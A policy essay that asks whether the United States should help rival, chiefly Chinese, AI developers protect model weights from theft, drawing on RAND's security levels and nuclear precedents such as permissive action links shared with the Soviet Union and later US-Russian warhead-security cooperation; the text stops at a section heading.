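# Sharing AI Weight-Protection Methods with Rival Developers: The Nuclear Security Precedents

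## The argument for helping a rival protect its AI models

Weight protection means preventing an unauthorised person or state from copying an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained system. American developers have most reason to fear foreign intelligence services, including China's. Some nuclear history suggests that the United States might also help Chinese developers guard their own models. During the Cold War, American officials discussed permissive action links (PALs) with the Soviet Union. These are coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the enabling code. After the Soviet collapse, American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together on nuclear security. The United States later gave Pakistan narrower help. It also began cooperating with China's weapons laboratories in the 1990s, but that cooperation collapsed.

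The nuclear precedents might support two claims about AI. First, a thief who steals model weights from a Chinese laboratory may be as dangerous to Americans as one who steals them from an American laboratory. Second, by offering help, the United States might show Beijing that it guards its own weights against thieves and is not using secrecy to secure dominance.

### What a thief gets, and what other routes give

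*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, is the fullest public account of the problem. It focuses on the weights because everything expensive about training ends up in them, including the computing time, the data and the improvements in method. It cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who wants to reproduce such a model has to assemble all those ingredients again. Someone who steals the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). At that price, the GPT-4 training budget would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The figures are old, but theft is attractive because running a stolen model costs so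 much less than training one.

A developer cannot recall a leaked copy of its model. According to RAND, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly by 2024. RAND based this count on press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The developer loses more than money when a model is stolen. Lisa Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, that a thief can strip out the safety training added before release, and that the developer no longer has any say over who uses the model or for what.

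Weights are also easier to guard than most of a laboratory's knowledge. They run to terabytes, so a large transfer is conspicuous, and most staff can do their work without being able to read the whole file. A later RAND study contrasts them with algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress, which are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Protecting weights does little to protect these insights. In 2023 an intruder in OpenAI's internal messaging system obtained details of system design, and in 2024 a former Google employee was charged with stealing AI trade secrets. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, cites both cases.

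Distillation is another way to acquire a model's abilities. A developer puts questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains a new model on them, without access to the weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has used distillation to transfer the reasoning ability of its own R1 model to smaller ones. The Cipher Brief article also repeats, without trying to settle, a claim that DeepSeek trained its V3 model on output from OpenAI's ChatGPT. Guarding a data centre does not prevent distillation, because customers receive the answers in the normal course of business. Other defences are needed, such as a cap on the number of queries from one account. A thief who stole the full weights of a large model could also distil it into smaller, cheaper ones and so get round some of the American controls on advanced chips.

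Open release narrows what an American offer could cover because, as RAND notes, securing particular copies of a model's weights has no value once the developer has published them for anyone to download. Thiergart said in May 2025, with some hesitation, that China was perhaps releasing the weights of most of the models it developed. Help with weight protection would matter for models that a Chinese developer keeps closed and, for the others, in the months before release.

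### Five levels of protection

People in the field compare laboratories' protection using a scale that RAND introduced in the 2024 study. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from password guessing to military takeover. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and the experts estimated how feasible each attack was for each class. Each security level is the protection a system needs to withstand the matching class of attacker, and it includes all the measures of the levels below it.

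| Level | Attackers the system can probably withstand | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attempts |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Lone professional hackers; capable groups with other priorities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
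| SL5 | The most cyber-capable institutions in their top-priority operations | The rare, most heavily resourced operations of the strongest states |

SL4 and SL5 differ in the attacker's effort as much as in the attacker's identity. An SL4 system can probably withstand the kind of operation that the strongest states can mount more than a hundred times a year, while SL5 is meant for a system that such a state has made a priority target. RAND offers the levels as a guide for security teams, not as a compliance standard. The experts agreed far more about the abilities of weak attackers than about those of states, so the scale is least certain at the top, which matters most between Washington and Beijing.

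In May 2025, Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group of about 40 people working towards SL5, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few of the most advanced were perhaps beginning on SL4, and that some were well behind. She added that none of this had been stated publicly. This is one informed person's impression, now more than a year old, and laboratories may have moved a good deal since. She said more firmly that the industry was not on track even to have the option of SL5, the top of the scale. Specialists have since produced a first revision of a standard for that level, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which describes the attackers it addresses as having expertise years ahead of the public state of the art.

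If her estimate was roughly right, American developers did not then have the highest level of protection and so could not have offered it to a rival. Sharing their own practices would have helped a rival reach only the middle of the scale, which is enough to stop criminals and many insiders but not a determined state.

### Why a locked laboratory can look threatening

The best-known treatment of the security dilemma is a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state feel less safe, and the second state's response leaves both worse off, even if neither intended harm. Jervis thought the severity of the problem depended on whether attack or defence had the advantage, and on whether observers could tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. If they can,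 a state that wants only safety can show this by what it builds.

Suppose an American laboratory removes its model weights from researchers' laptops, keeps them only in a guarded data centre, gives fewer people access and brings in government advisers. Officials in Beijing would have to guess why, even though none of these steps is an attack. The laboratory may be trying to keep a dangerous model from criminals, terrorists and spies, or it may equally be trying to keep a lead that the United States could later use to apply military or economic pressure. The measures would look the same from outside in either case.

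American advocates of weight protection do not always reassure Chinese officials about its purpose. The Cipher Brief article recommends that the government work with developers to secure unreleased models to preserve "America's technological edge" over China, which it puts seven to ten months behind. It warns that stolen models could serve Chinese cyber operations and that Chinese companies could undercut American ones on price. The article does not separate preventing theft from protecting a lead, so a Chinese official who read it could fairly conclude that American weight protection serves both ends. This complicates the argument for offering to share protection methods, because that argument tends to treat the two aims as alternatives.

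If Chinese leaders conclude that American laboratories are locking down their models to gain dominance, they have more reason to steal, speed up their own programmes and lock down in turn. Americans would then face the same uncertainty about the motives of a closed Chinese laboratory. An offer to help with protection is meant to interrupt this cycle. The reasoning is that a state that wanted to be the only one with secure models would be unlikely to teach a rival how to secure its own.

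### Who has drawn the nuclear parallel

Several people have proposed something like a nuclear lock for AI, though not for model weights. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has studied American decisions to share nuclear safety technology, quotes Jason Matheny's 2020 call for a "Permissive Action Link for AI", which concerned safety technology. Matheny was then a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and had founded a research centre at Georgetown University, as CSET's *AI War Games and the Challenge of China* records. That May, he said on the podcast Eye on AI (2020) that his work for the Commission was on cooperation with allies and partners.

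The Commission took up a related idea in its 2021 final report. In the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, it urged the United States to "double down" on features that stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming such weapons. According to Ding, the full text compares these features to PALs and raises the possibility of sharing them with Russia and China. The recommendation was limited to the use of weapons.

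Weight protection is closer to the fences, guards and inventories used in nuclear security than to a PAL. A PAL is part of the weapon, so it stays with the bomb if a thief takes it, whereas a stolen copy of the weights leaves behind the protection provided by the building, network and staff. American help to other nuclear states has also included fences, guards and inventories.

The closest recent use of the parallel is a RAND commentary, *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), which cites the cooperation on PALs to suggest that Americans may again want to keep a competitor safer for their own sake. It addresses AI safety in general and warns that technical cooperation could strengthen Chinese AI, so discussing risk management and incident reporting may be safer.

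### The argument in five premises

Sharing weight protection therefore has few declared advocates, and the premises below are a reconstruction of what a case for it would have to assume. The practical claim, that helping would make the United States safer, requires the first three premises and a rival willing to accept the help. The claim about motives depends mainly on the fourth premise and on the rival believing it.

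1. *Help in guarding a dangerous asset need not give away the asset.* A developer can explain how it limits access to its weights without sending anyone the weights. Some of this help is already public, since RAND printed its recommended measures level by level for anyone to read. The harder cases are specialised hardware and tacit knowledge, the know-how that passes between people who work together and that documents do not carry.

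2. *Theft from the rival would harm the giver too.* A thief with a copy of a capable model can run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, against targets in any country. How much harm follows depends on the model and on the thief. A criminal group with a Chinese model that is good at cyberattacks is a danger to American companies. If the thief is an American intelligence agency, Washington may well count the theft as a gain.

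3. *The help neither raises the rival's capabilities nor exposes the giver's defences.* The RAND commentary gives reasons to doubt the first half where safety techniques are concerned. Developers can use training on human ratings to instil whatever values they choose, and a test of a model's hacking ability can double as training material for hacking. Access controls and guarded server rooms do not make a model cleverer in this way, but a developer that trusts its security may put stronger models to riskier uses. As for the second half, a rival who learns how American laboratories protect their weights also learns what it would have to defeat.

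4. *A giver that sought dominance would be less willing to make the offer.* This is the idea of a costly signal, an act that reveals intentions because a party with other intentions would be less willing to do it. The cost is easiest to see at the top of the scale. For a Chinese laboratory, the most cyber-capable institutions in the world include American ones, and real help towards SL4 or SL5 would make American spying harder. Advice on passwords would cost the giver almost nothing and would reveal correspondingly little.

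5. *The rival would believe the offer and accept it.* Among the 38 attack routes on RAND's list are deliberate backdoors in security products and the compromise of a supplier. From the receiving end, security help from a rival state is hard to tell from either. Belief and acceptance can also come apart. Chinese officials might turn down American equipment and still draw some conclusion from the fact that Washington offered it, or a Chinese company might take the advice, check every line of it, and think no better of American intentions.

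## Telling a rival the idea: nuclear locks and the Soviet Union

Between 1961 and 1963, American officials let the Soviet Union know that nuclear weapons could carry coded locks, called permissive action links (PALs), and that the United States was installing them. They shared the principle through a magazine, a speech and meetings between experts, but did not hand over a device. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding 2024) classifies what they shared as basic safety and security technology. How relevant the episode is to protecting model weights depends on how much of making a PAL is knowing the idea and how much is engineering.

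### How the lock works

A permissive action link (PAL) interrupts the circuits that prepare a weapon to detonate. Harold Agnew, a physicist who later directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, described a prototype in a 1961 memorandum. Engineers would put a small decoder in a hard-to-reach part of the weapon and run a cable from it to a connector the crew could access. A switch in the decoder would keep the arming circuits disconnected until someone sent the right signal through the connector. A survey of PALs hosted by Columbia University reproduces this passage, but its compiler warns that parts of the survey are guesswork because little about the devices is public.

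The code makes the weapon usable but is not an order to use it. American forces receive that order in a separate message and check that it is genuine. A PAL therefore guards against someone who has the weapon but not the code, such as a thief, an allied soldier or an officer acting alone.

The United States first worried about allied soldiers using its nuclear weapons without permission. Around 1960, a team inspecting American weapons in Europe found an allied aircraft, German or Turkish (accounts differ), ready for take-off with operational nuclear weapons aboard and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, one of the inspectors, told him to shoot the bomb instead. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered a crash programme to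 fit permissive action links (PALs) to weapons in Europe, and directed the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for building the weapons, to study more advanced devices urgently (White House, 1962).

The locks changed a good deal over the next decades, as the Columbia survey records:

| Version | Code | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Early combination locks | Three digits, later four | Block a cavity, a circuit or the arming controls; two people can each hold half of a four-digit code |
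| Category A | Four digits | Electromechanical switch for missiles; the crew plugs in a portable device to enter the code |
| Category B | Four digits | Used on bombs; aircrew can work it from the cockpit, and staff can change the code |
| Category C | Six digits | Disables the bomb after too many wrong entries |
| Category D | Six digits | Accepts several codes, including some for training and some that disable the weapon |
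| Category F | Twelve digits | Similar to Category D, with a longer code and at least some electronic parts |

A declassified description in the archive The President and the Bomb lists Category A locks on the Pershing missile's warhead and Category B locks on several aircraft bombs. Some sources list a five-digit code for Category A, and most leave out Category C, which may only be a later model of B.

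A thief without the code could wire around an early PAL. Designers disguised the switch so that nobody could recognise it without the manual. They buried later versions deep inside the weapon, and in some weapons they wrapped the lock or the whole weapon in a skin that ruins the weapon if pierced. Scientists at the Livermore laboratory began work in 1961 on a weapon that would disable itself if someone tampered with its lock, and by 1964 they had shown that this could work.

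Peter Stein and Peter Feaver wrote in a 1987 study, quoted in the Columbia survey, that Category D and F weapons become permanently inoperative after too many false codes or an attempted bypass. The weapon must then go back to the plant for reassembly. They reported that experts believed even someone with a set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate one without the code. Admiral Gerald Miller had been more cautious before Congress in 1976, speaking only of reducing the probability of an unauthorised detonation.

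Any competent engineer could understand a coded switch from a paragraph of description. A weapon that makes itself unusable when someone tampers with it is much harder to build, and its designers must work from the internal design of the particular weapon they want to protect.

### How Washington told Moscow

In 1961 the *Saturday Evening Post*, a mass-market American magazine, published an article on the subject that the Pentagon had helped to prepare. Soviet officials followed the American press, so the article was a convenient way to reach them. Neither government had to open negotiations, and Moscow could use the information without acknowledging its source.

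The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the danger more pressing. American Jupiter missiles stood in Turkey with warheads that had no PALs, and Turkey controlled the missiles themselves. Kennedy had the Joint Chiefs of Staff order the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without his explicit permission. Soviet weapons also relied on procedure, and nothing in the weapons themselves blocked their use. According to Podvig (2025), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, units under the early Soviet system compared the codes in an order with codes that the General Staff had sent them in advance.

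In December 1962, about two months after the crisis, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, spoke about the locks in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Because he was a senior official speaking openly, the message was harder to dismiss as journalism. Americans raised the subject again in 1963, at a meeting in Chicago and at a Pugwash conference, one of a series that brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Unlike magazine readers, Soviet participants at such meetings could question the people explaining the locks.

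The Defense Department was acting in its own interest. A Soviet weapon that a rogue officer fired at the United States would do as much damage as one fired on orders from Moscow, and American leaders with minutes to decide might not be able to tell the difference. Ding argues more generally that a state has a stake in how well a hostile rival guards its weapons, because it may mistake an accident for an attack. Explaining the principle also posed little risk to the United States, because knowing that a lock exists gives an enemy neither the code nor a way around the mechanism.

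The Americans were describing a device they had barely begun to use. In March 1963, months after McNaughton's speech, the National Security Council was still trying to speed up the work with its *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). During a quarrel between two NATO members in 1974, the Secretary of Defense learned that many tactical nuclear weapons still had no PALs. Although the United States had invented the device, its military did not finish fitting them until 1976, fourteen years after Kennedy's order.

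Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, remarked on how simple the concept was. Ding argues that this is true of the early locks but not of the later technologies, of a kind that Washington withheld from China and Pakistan in the 1990s and after. He treats these as complex enough that scientists would have had to work together to pass them on. The table above supports him. Someone who had heard of Category A could have built something like it, but a weapons designer who had heard of Category F would have learned mainly what to aim for.

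### The fear that safer weapons would be readier ones

Some Americans objected at the time that better control over its weapons would let the Soviet Union go to full alert in a crisis. A government that doubts its control has reason to store warheads away from the missiles and aircraft that would deliver them. Early Soviet practice fits this. Warheads probably stayed in storage even after the first intercontinental missiles arrived, and Podvig finds no indication that Soviet bombers ever flew patrols with nuclear weapons. Bringing warheads out takes time, and the other side may notice. If Moscow trusted its locks, it could ready its forces sooner and with less fear of losing control of them.

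American experience gave this objection some weight, because a Soviet general could have reasoned as the American military did. The American military resisted PALs for a long time. According to the Columbia survey, it accepted them because they let commanders scatter their weapons in a tense period, so that an enemy could not easily destroy or capture them, and still control their use.

The Defense Department went ahead, which makes sense only if it thought an unauthorised launch was the greater danger. Whether it was right depends on what Soviet leaders would have done without locks. If they distrusted their own officers enough to keep the warheads in storage through any crisis, telling them about locks risked removing a useful restraint. But leaders who expect an attack on their storage sites have a strong reason to move the warheads out, even without locks. In that case the United States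 would face a Soviet force on alert either way, and would be safer if the weapons had locks. Soviet leaders seem likely to have moved unlocked warheads out in a severe crisis, but probably not in a mild one.

The restraint would not have lasted anyway, because by the late 1960s the Soviet Union had missiles it could keep ready to fire in peacetime. Locks may also have made that readiness somewhat less dangerous. On warning of an attack, Soviet leaders could send a preliminary command that made a launch physically possible, presumably by releasing some of the locks, and decide later whether to fire.

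Better security might also encourage bolder use of AI models, and the reply made in the nuclear case does not transfer easily. It assumed that a crisis would force the Soviet Union to ready its weapons however good or bad its locks were. Commercial competition may put as much pressure on a Chinese laboratory, but if weak security is holding the laboratory back, help with security would remove that restraint.

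### Whether the Soviet Union took the advice

The failed coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 made control of the Soviet arsenal an urgent public question, and several descriptions of that control date from then or soon after. That September, the Los Angeles Times (1991), citing two experts, including Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, reported that all Soviet long-range weapons, on land and at sea, had electronic locks. Crews could fire them only after the leadership released special codes. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button* describes "enabling" codes that must be typed into control systems, in some cases at the launch site. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the Russian command system also prevents anyone from sending an unauthorised launch command through it.

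Thomas Reed, a former Secretary of the Air Force, gave a contrary account in a 2004 memoir. The Columbia survey cites him as saying that the Soviets never had PALs and relied on people watching other people, who were themselves watched. But it also notes a hint from a former Soviet general, Anatoli Gribkov, that the Soviets did at some point have technical controls. Part of the disagreement may be over words. The United States has PALs inside its weapons and also separate coded switches that stop an aircraft or missile from releasing an armed weapon. Codes typed in at a launch site sound more like the separate switches. Reed could be right that Soviet warheads had no American-style locks, and Blair could be right that crews could not launch the missiles without codes.

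The accounts also differ on when Washington first approached Moscow. The Columbia survey puts it as early as 1971 and adds that the Soviets were not interested, whereas Ding's case runs from 1961 to 1963. Both accounts could be correct if the Americans made their first direct offer in 1971 and had relied on publicity and informal meetings until then. In that case, Moscow turned down the direct offer but still had locks on its missiles at some point.

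None of this shows that the Soviets installed locks because of what the Americans had told them. Podvig says that blocking devices came "much later" than the early weapons, a timing that is consistent with American influence but also with other causes. The Soviet leadership had long insisted on tight political control over the armed forces, so it had its own reason to want locks. Once its missiles could stand ready with warheads fitted, it could no longer rely on keeping the two apart. A Soviet record connecting the decision to McNaughton's speech or the Pugwash talks would settle the matter. Without one, the evidence supports at most the conclusion that disclosure may have helped and did no visible harm.

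### Helping France without showing the design

In the 1970s Americans found another way to help, this time with an ally, France. Earlier administrations had refused to assist the French nuclear programme because they feared that French weapons might start an arms race in Western Europe or even trigger a nuclear war, as the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* explains. President Nixon reversed the policy, and the turning point came in 1970, according to declassified papers discussed in WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*. The public learned of the help only in 1989, when the political scientist Richard Ullman described it in *Foreign Policy* after interviewing more than 100 former officials. *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (Burr, 2011) reports that the assistance covered ballistic missiles as well as warheads and began much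 earlier than people had realised.

The papers confirm that the Americans used a method called negative guidance. French scientists would describe their work, and the Americans would tell them whether they were on the right track without disclosing how American weapons worked. If a French team was choosing between two designs for a component, an American who knew that one of them would fail could say so, saving the French the time and cost of finding out themselves.

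The method suited the legal limits on sharing nuclear information. Ullman argued that the cooperation violated a 1958 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act, which by implication limited such help to Britain. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France* reported that the White House denied breaking the law and objected to the word "covert". Ullman conceded that after Henry Kissinger and the French foreign minister, Michel Jobert, had settled the arrangement, the participants took care to respect the limits on disclosing certain kinds of information. The French government confirmed the help and insisted that its deterrent remained independent.

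Some of the cooperation concerned weapon safety, where American officials were sometimes impatient with the restrictions. In 1971 John Morse, a senior Pentagon official for European affairs, wrote that the United States should as a matter of principle be working on weapon safety with interested allies, and occasionally even with potential enemies. He found it hard to understand why nobody had pressed the matter before.

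Negative guidance could also be used for AI. A Chinese laboratory could describe how it stores its weights and who has access to them, and an American reviewer could point out weaknesses without describing any American system. The risk of disclosure would then fall on the party receiving help, which has to reveal its own design. France could accept that with an ally, but a Chinese laboratory would be describing its defences to a citizen of the country whose intelligence agencies it may most want to keep out.

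The reviewer also reveals information. If an American can immediately say that a particular defence will fail, the Chinese may infer that someone in the United States has already defeated it. The French case also does not show that such help leaves a partner's capabilities unchanged, because Nixon wanted a more effective French force and negative guidance was one way to get it.

### What an idea leaves undone

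The Soviet case supports a limited form of the first of the five premises. American officials told an enemy how to make its most dangerous weapons safer. They gave up almost nothing by doing so and revealed nothing about how to build a bomb. They did it because they thought an unauthorised Soviet launch would hurt Americans, which is the second premise. They did not have to trust Moscow, and Soviet engineers could judge for themselves whether a coded switch was a good idea, so the Soviets did not have to trust the Americans either.

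Telling a rival the idea does not give it a working system. During the 1991 coup, nearly three decades after Ann Arbor, the physicist Roald Sagdeyev, who had run the Soviet space research institute, said he had long worried about the state of Soviet command and control. A proposal for American and Soviet experts to work together more closely on improving it had come to nothing, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. Sagdeyev had also urged the Americans to send better computers, because Soviet technology was "coming from the Stone Age".

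The Columbia survey's guess about why PALs remain classified rests on a similar distinction. The lock itself may contain little that is sensitive, but a group that learned how to defeat the tamper-resistant skin around it could use a stolen American bomb. Revealing those details would have exposed American defences, while explaining the principle of a coded switch did not.

RAND's recommendations for protecting model weights are already public, so weight protection has reached the stage that nuclear locks reached in 1963. An American offer to share only those recommendations would add little. An offer that also covered specialised hardware, or the experience of people who have defended a laboratory against a determined state, would require American and Chinese engineers to do something that the disclosures of 1961 to 1963 did not.

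## Building security together: American and Russian weapons laboratories

In the 1990s American and Russian weapons engineers went beyond exchanging ideas and began to build and test security equipment together. Their laboratories went first, and the two defence ministries followed, in talks that lasted until 2013. *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023) collects the memories of 22 participants from both countries. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, one of the three American weapons laboratories, when the work began. He and the participants are proud of the work, so their accounts are better evidence of how it proceeded than of how much it achieved.

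### Learning to work next to secrets

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union were still testing nuclear weapons and planning for war with each other. That year, in the Joint Verification Experiment, each let the other's scientists measure the force of an underground nuclear explosion at its test site. One method was to run a cable close to the bomb and time how fast the shock wave crushed it. Soviet scientists worried that the cable would also pick up electrical signals that revealed something about the weapon, and at first they could not explain the worry without disclosing part of the secret. The solution was to filter out the high-frequency part of the signal, which was not needed to measure the blast. Evgeny Avrorin, of the weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk, said that for him the trust this built was the experiment's most important result.

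The Soviet collapse made nuclear security urgent. Warheads stood in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as well as Russia, and unclassified estimates put the 1990 stockpile at about 40,000, according to a former Pentagon team leader's account published by the Stimson Center, a Washington research organisation. A Soviet delegation came to Washington in November 1991, while Congress was passing the Nunn-Lugar law, which authorised American help with moving, storing and dismantling Soviet weapons safely. The delegation's leader, Viktor Mikhailov, who later became Russia's minister of atomic energy, was most interested in emergency equipment and containers for plutonium.

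The Russians had motives besides need. Rady Ilkaev, of the Sarov weapons laboratory, told Hecker's roundtable that after the Chernobyl reactor disaster Russian specialists wanted safeguards that depended less on people behaving correctly. The Americans were ahead in such safeguards, and he wanted to see how theirs worked.

On the sidelines of a December 1992 meeting about plutonium storage, Russian visitors to Los Alamos asked to talk about taking warheads apart. Their host, Paul White, passed the request to Washington, which was slow to respond. Sandia, the American laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of weapons, set aside $1 million from its weapons budget and, with the State Department's approval, began holding seminars with the Russians. By the end of September 1993 it had 40 projects under way, worth $500,000 in all. These small projects brought several hundred Russian specialists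 into contact with Americans. Rodion Voznyuk of Snezhinsk thought the seminars mattered because they showed Russian security officers that scientists could talk without breaking the rules.

The governments followed in December 1994 with an agreement to exchange technical information on "Nuclear Warhead Safety and Security", according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons*. Participants call it WSSX, for Warhead Safety and Security Exchange. It took only three short rounds of negotiation. American and Russian experts jointly chaired three working groups, which covered dismantling warheads, protecting weapons from outside threats, and emergency response and the handling of sensitive information. Kassianova and Hecker (2023), in *The Human Dimension*, credit the personal relationships behind such work for much of its success. The seminars also needed officials willing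 to approve them. David Nokes, who ran Sandia's effort, recalled a bureaucracy "geared to preventing collaboration", in which many people still thought of Russia as the enemy.

### Equipment that stayed outside the weapon

The first American help that Russian officers accepted was armoured blankets, which they laid over warheads being returned to Russia by train from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Railway cars, tools for emergency teams and protective equipment followed. German Smirnov, who chaired the Russian side of the working group on storage and transport, said the group could move quickly because its subject was the least sensitive of the three.

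In April 1995 the Pentagon began direct talks with the 12th Main Directorate, the branch of the Russian defence ministry that guards the warhead stockpile. The Pentagon bought the directorate 50 kilometres of triple-layered fencing with microwave sensors. The Russians would not yet let Americans learn about the sites, so they transported and installed the fencing themselves. As with the blankets, the Americans could supply the fencing without knowing where a warhead was or how it worked, and Russian engineers could examine every part before using it.

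A separate programme dealt with plutonium and enriched uranium held outside weapons. Officials can count warheads one by one, but a plant that processes nuclear material has to measure how much it holds at each stage, and small errors can hide a theft. In *The Experience of Russia and the United States in Cooperation*, Antipov, Ponomarev-Stepnoi and Sukhoruchkin write that the programme succeeded because it met urgent interests of both countries from the outset. Avrorin said it had significantly improved the protection and accounting systems at Snezhinsk.

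Russians did much of the design work even on this kind of equipment. For a site storing material from dismantled weapons, the Sarov laboratory designed conveyor lines, an accounting system and radiation detectors for people and vehicles, according to a history on the website of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Sarov also designed the containers, and manufacturers produced a batch of about 28,000 in 1996.

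### Counting Russian warheads with American software

An inventory of warheads reveals much more about the weapons than a fence does, because it shows how many there are, where they are and who has handled them. In the mid-1990s each Russian warhead travelled with a paper passport that recorded every transfer and repair, and storage sites faxed their figures to headquarters over secure lines. The 12th Main Directorate estimated that a complete audit would take two to three weeks.

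The Stimson Center account describes how Americans persuaded the directorate to try something faster. In 1995 they set up a mock control centre in Moscow with several remote terminals, running database software from the American company Oracle. They filled the database with dummy data drawn from unclassified history and showed how it would handle a shipment, a change of custody and a full audit. Consultants from the Pentagon office that managed the American warhead inventory helped prepare the demonstration. The Russians would design their own database and enter the real data after the Americans had left.

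The Russians worried that the software might contain a backdoor, and that someone outside the building might pick up the electronic signals that computers give off. After weeks of negotiation, Oracle let Russian specialists read its code in a secure room at its California headquarters, where they could not bring electronics or even pen and paper. The Russian defence ministry also reviewed the software and X-rayed the hardware before use. To block the signals, the Pentagon paid for shielding in the walls of the server rooms. Export law barred the Americans from sharing classified shielding standards, so they supplied the best commercial material they could find.

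The Pentagon then equipped 42 sites in three phases (18, 13 and 11) for a total of about $115 million. According to the directorate, a full audit took a couple of hours afterwards. The Americans provided the buildings, computers and software, and the Russians provided their own encryption. After the Pentagon confirmed that the Moscow command centre was complete, the Russians did not let Americans back inside.

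A Chinese laboratory that received American security software would have the same fear of a backdoor. In the Russian case, the supplier overcame this fear by letting the recipient's experts examine its product. This suggests that the fifth premise, that the rival would believe and accept an offer, can hold when the rival can check what it receives. The shielding also has some bearing on motives, because Washington paid to protect Russian warhead data from electronic spies, the most capable of whom were presumably American. It is hard to say how much American intelligence gave up, since the shielding was only commercial grade.

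### TOBOS: monitoring the containers

The database depended on people recording what they did. Engineers at Sandia and at VNIIA, the Moscow institute that was its closest Russian counterpart, wanted equipment that would monitor the stored containers directly and raise an alarm if someone tampered with one. Sandia built a platform called T-1, and Russian weapons institutes and companies developed the Automated Monitoring and Inventory System, or AMIS. The laboratories then exchanged systems, and VNIIA tested T-1 in Moscow while Sandia tested AMIS. Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA reported that both worked and did similar jobs.

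*Weapon Storage Technology Demonstration Facility*, by Mann, Sviridov and Zimovets, describes the Moscow building where VNIIA, with Sandia's support, tested the equipment from December 1999. A test began when a truck delivered a container. Staff lifted it off with a crane and wheeled it to a reception room, where they checked the contents, attached a monitoring device and entered the container in the inventory. They then moved it to a vault, where the device sent regular reports to an on-site alarm station and to VNIIA's main laboratory 15 kilometres away.

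The building was an unclassified mock-up of a Russian military storage building. Americans could see the general order of operations, the equipment and how well it performed, and they could show the Russians the same for T-1. The Americans did not see a real warhead store, and Russian officials could judge the system without exposing one. Snezhinsk did something similar in its dismantling work. Photographs in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *WSSX* show engineers demonstrating how to find and remove explosives from a model assembly.

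The next project, TOBOS (a Russian acronym for technologies to make hazardous systems secure), moved AMIS from the laboratory to the 12th Main Directorate, which offered test sites at a defence ministry research centre in the north of St Petersburg. Engineers tested versions there for storage buildings, road vehicles and trains. Military agencies from both countries took part alongside the laboratories, and Sviridov believed this was unique among WSSX projects. After TOBOS ended, work continued on installing some of the technology at Russian defence ministry sites.

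The participants in Hecker's roundtable don't directly explain why the Russians developed AMIS further when T-1 already worked, but their accounts suggest some reasons. A sensor on a warhead container transmits signals from inside the most secret buildings in the country, and a foreign sensor might send them to someone else. The Russians could build AMIS from parts they made and certified themselves. Mann and his colleagues add that equipment must not disrupt normal work or be too difficult for staff to use, and only the Russian military knew its own routines. Pride was also a reason. Lev Ryabev, then a deputy minister of atomic energy, thought that a project that benefited only one side would create suspicion.

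Sandia therefore contributed mainly its experience of designing and testing such systems to TOBOS, rather than a product. The exchange went further than the negative guidance Americans had given France, because each side showed the other a working design. It is also the nearest nuclear equivalent to what American engineers would have to do to help a Chinese laboratory reach the upper levels of weight protection.

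### What outsiders could verify

Moon (2017), in slides for a National Academy of Sciences symposium on the programme, listed its results up to February 2010. The United States had helped to deactivate 7,522 of 13,300 warheads and to eliminate 155 of 233 bombers and 32 of 48 ballistic missile submarines. Inspectors can watch workers cut up bombers and submarines because they are large, but warheads are small, and deactivating a warhead does not destroy it.

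According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, most of the monitoring that Washington and Moscow agreed on was meant to build confidence and was not strict enough to prove compliance. It covered parts of both countries' weapons complexes but not the warhead facilities. The laboratories developed methods for confirming that a dismantled object had been a warhead, and after 2000 they held dozens of workshops on the subject. White said that neither government ever put the methods to practical use.

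The inventory system is weak evidence for the same reason. Americans could confirm that they had built and equipped the sites, but they had to take the directorate's word for how it used them and how long an audit took. When the programme expanded to bunkers at missile bases, the Pentagon relied on Russian assurances that the warheads there were not part of the deployed force. The Stimson Center account concludes that the world can be confident in both countries' control of their warheads. Eighteen years of technical talks give a programme leader good reason to believe that the system works, but weaker reason to believe that it includes every warhead.

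### Whether the aid paid for new weapons

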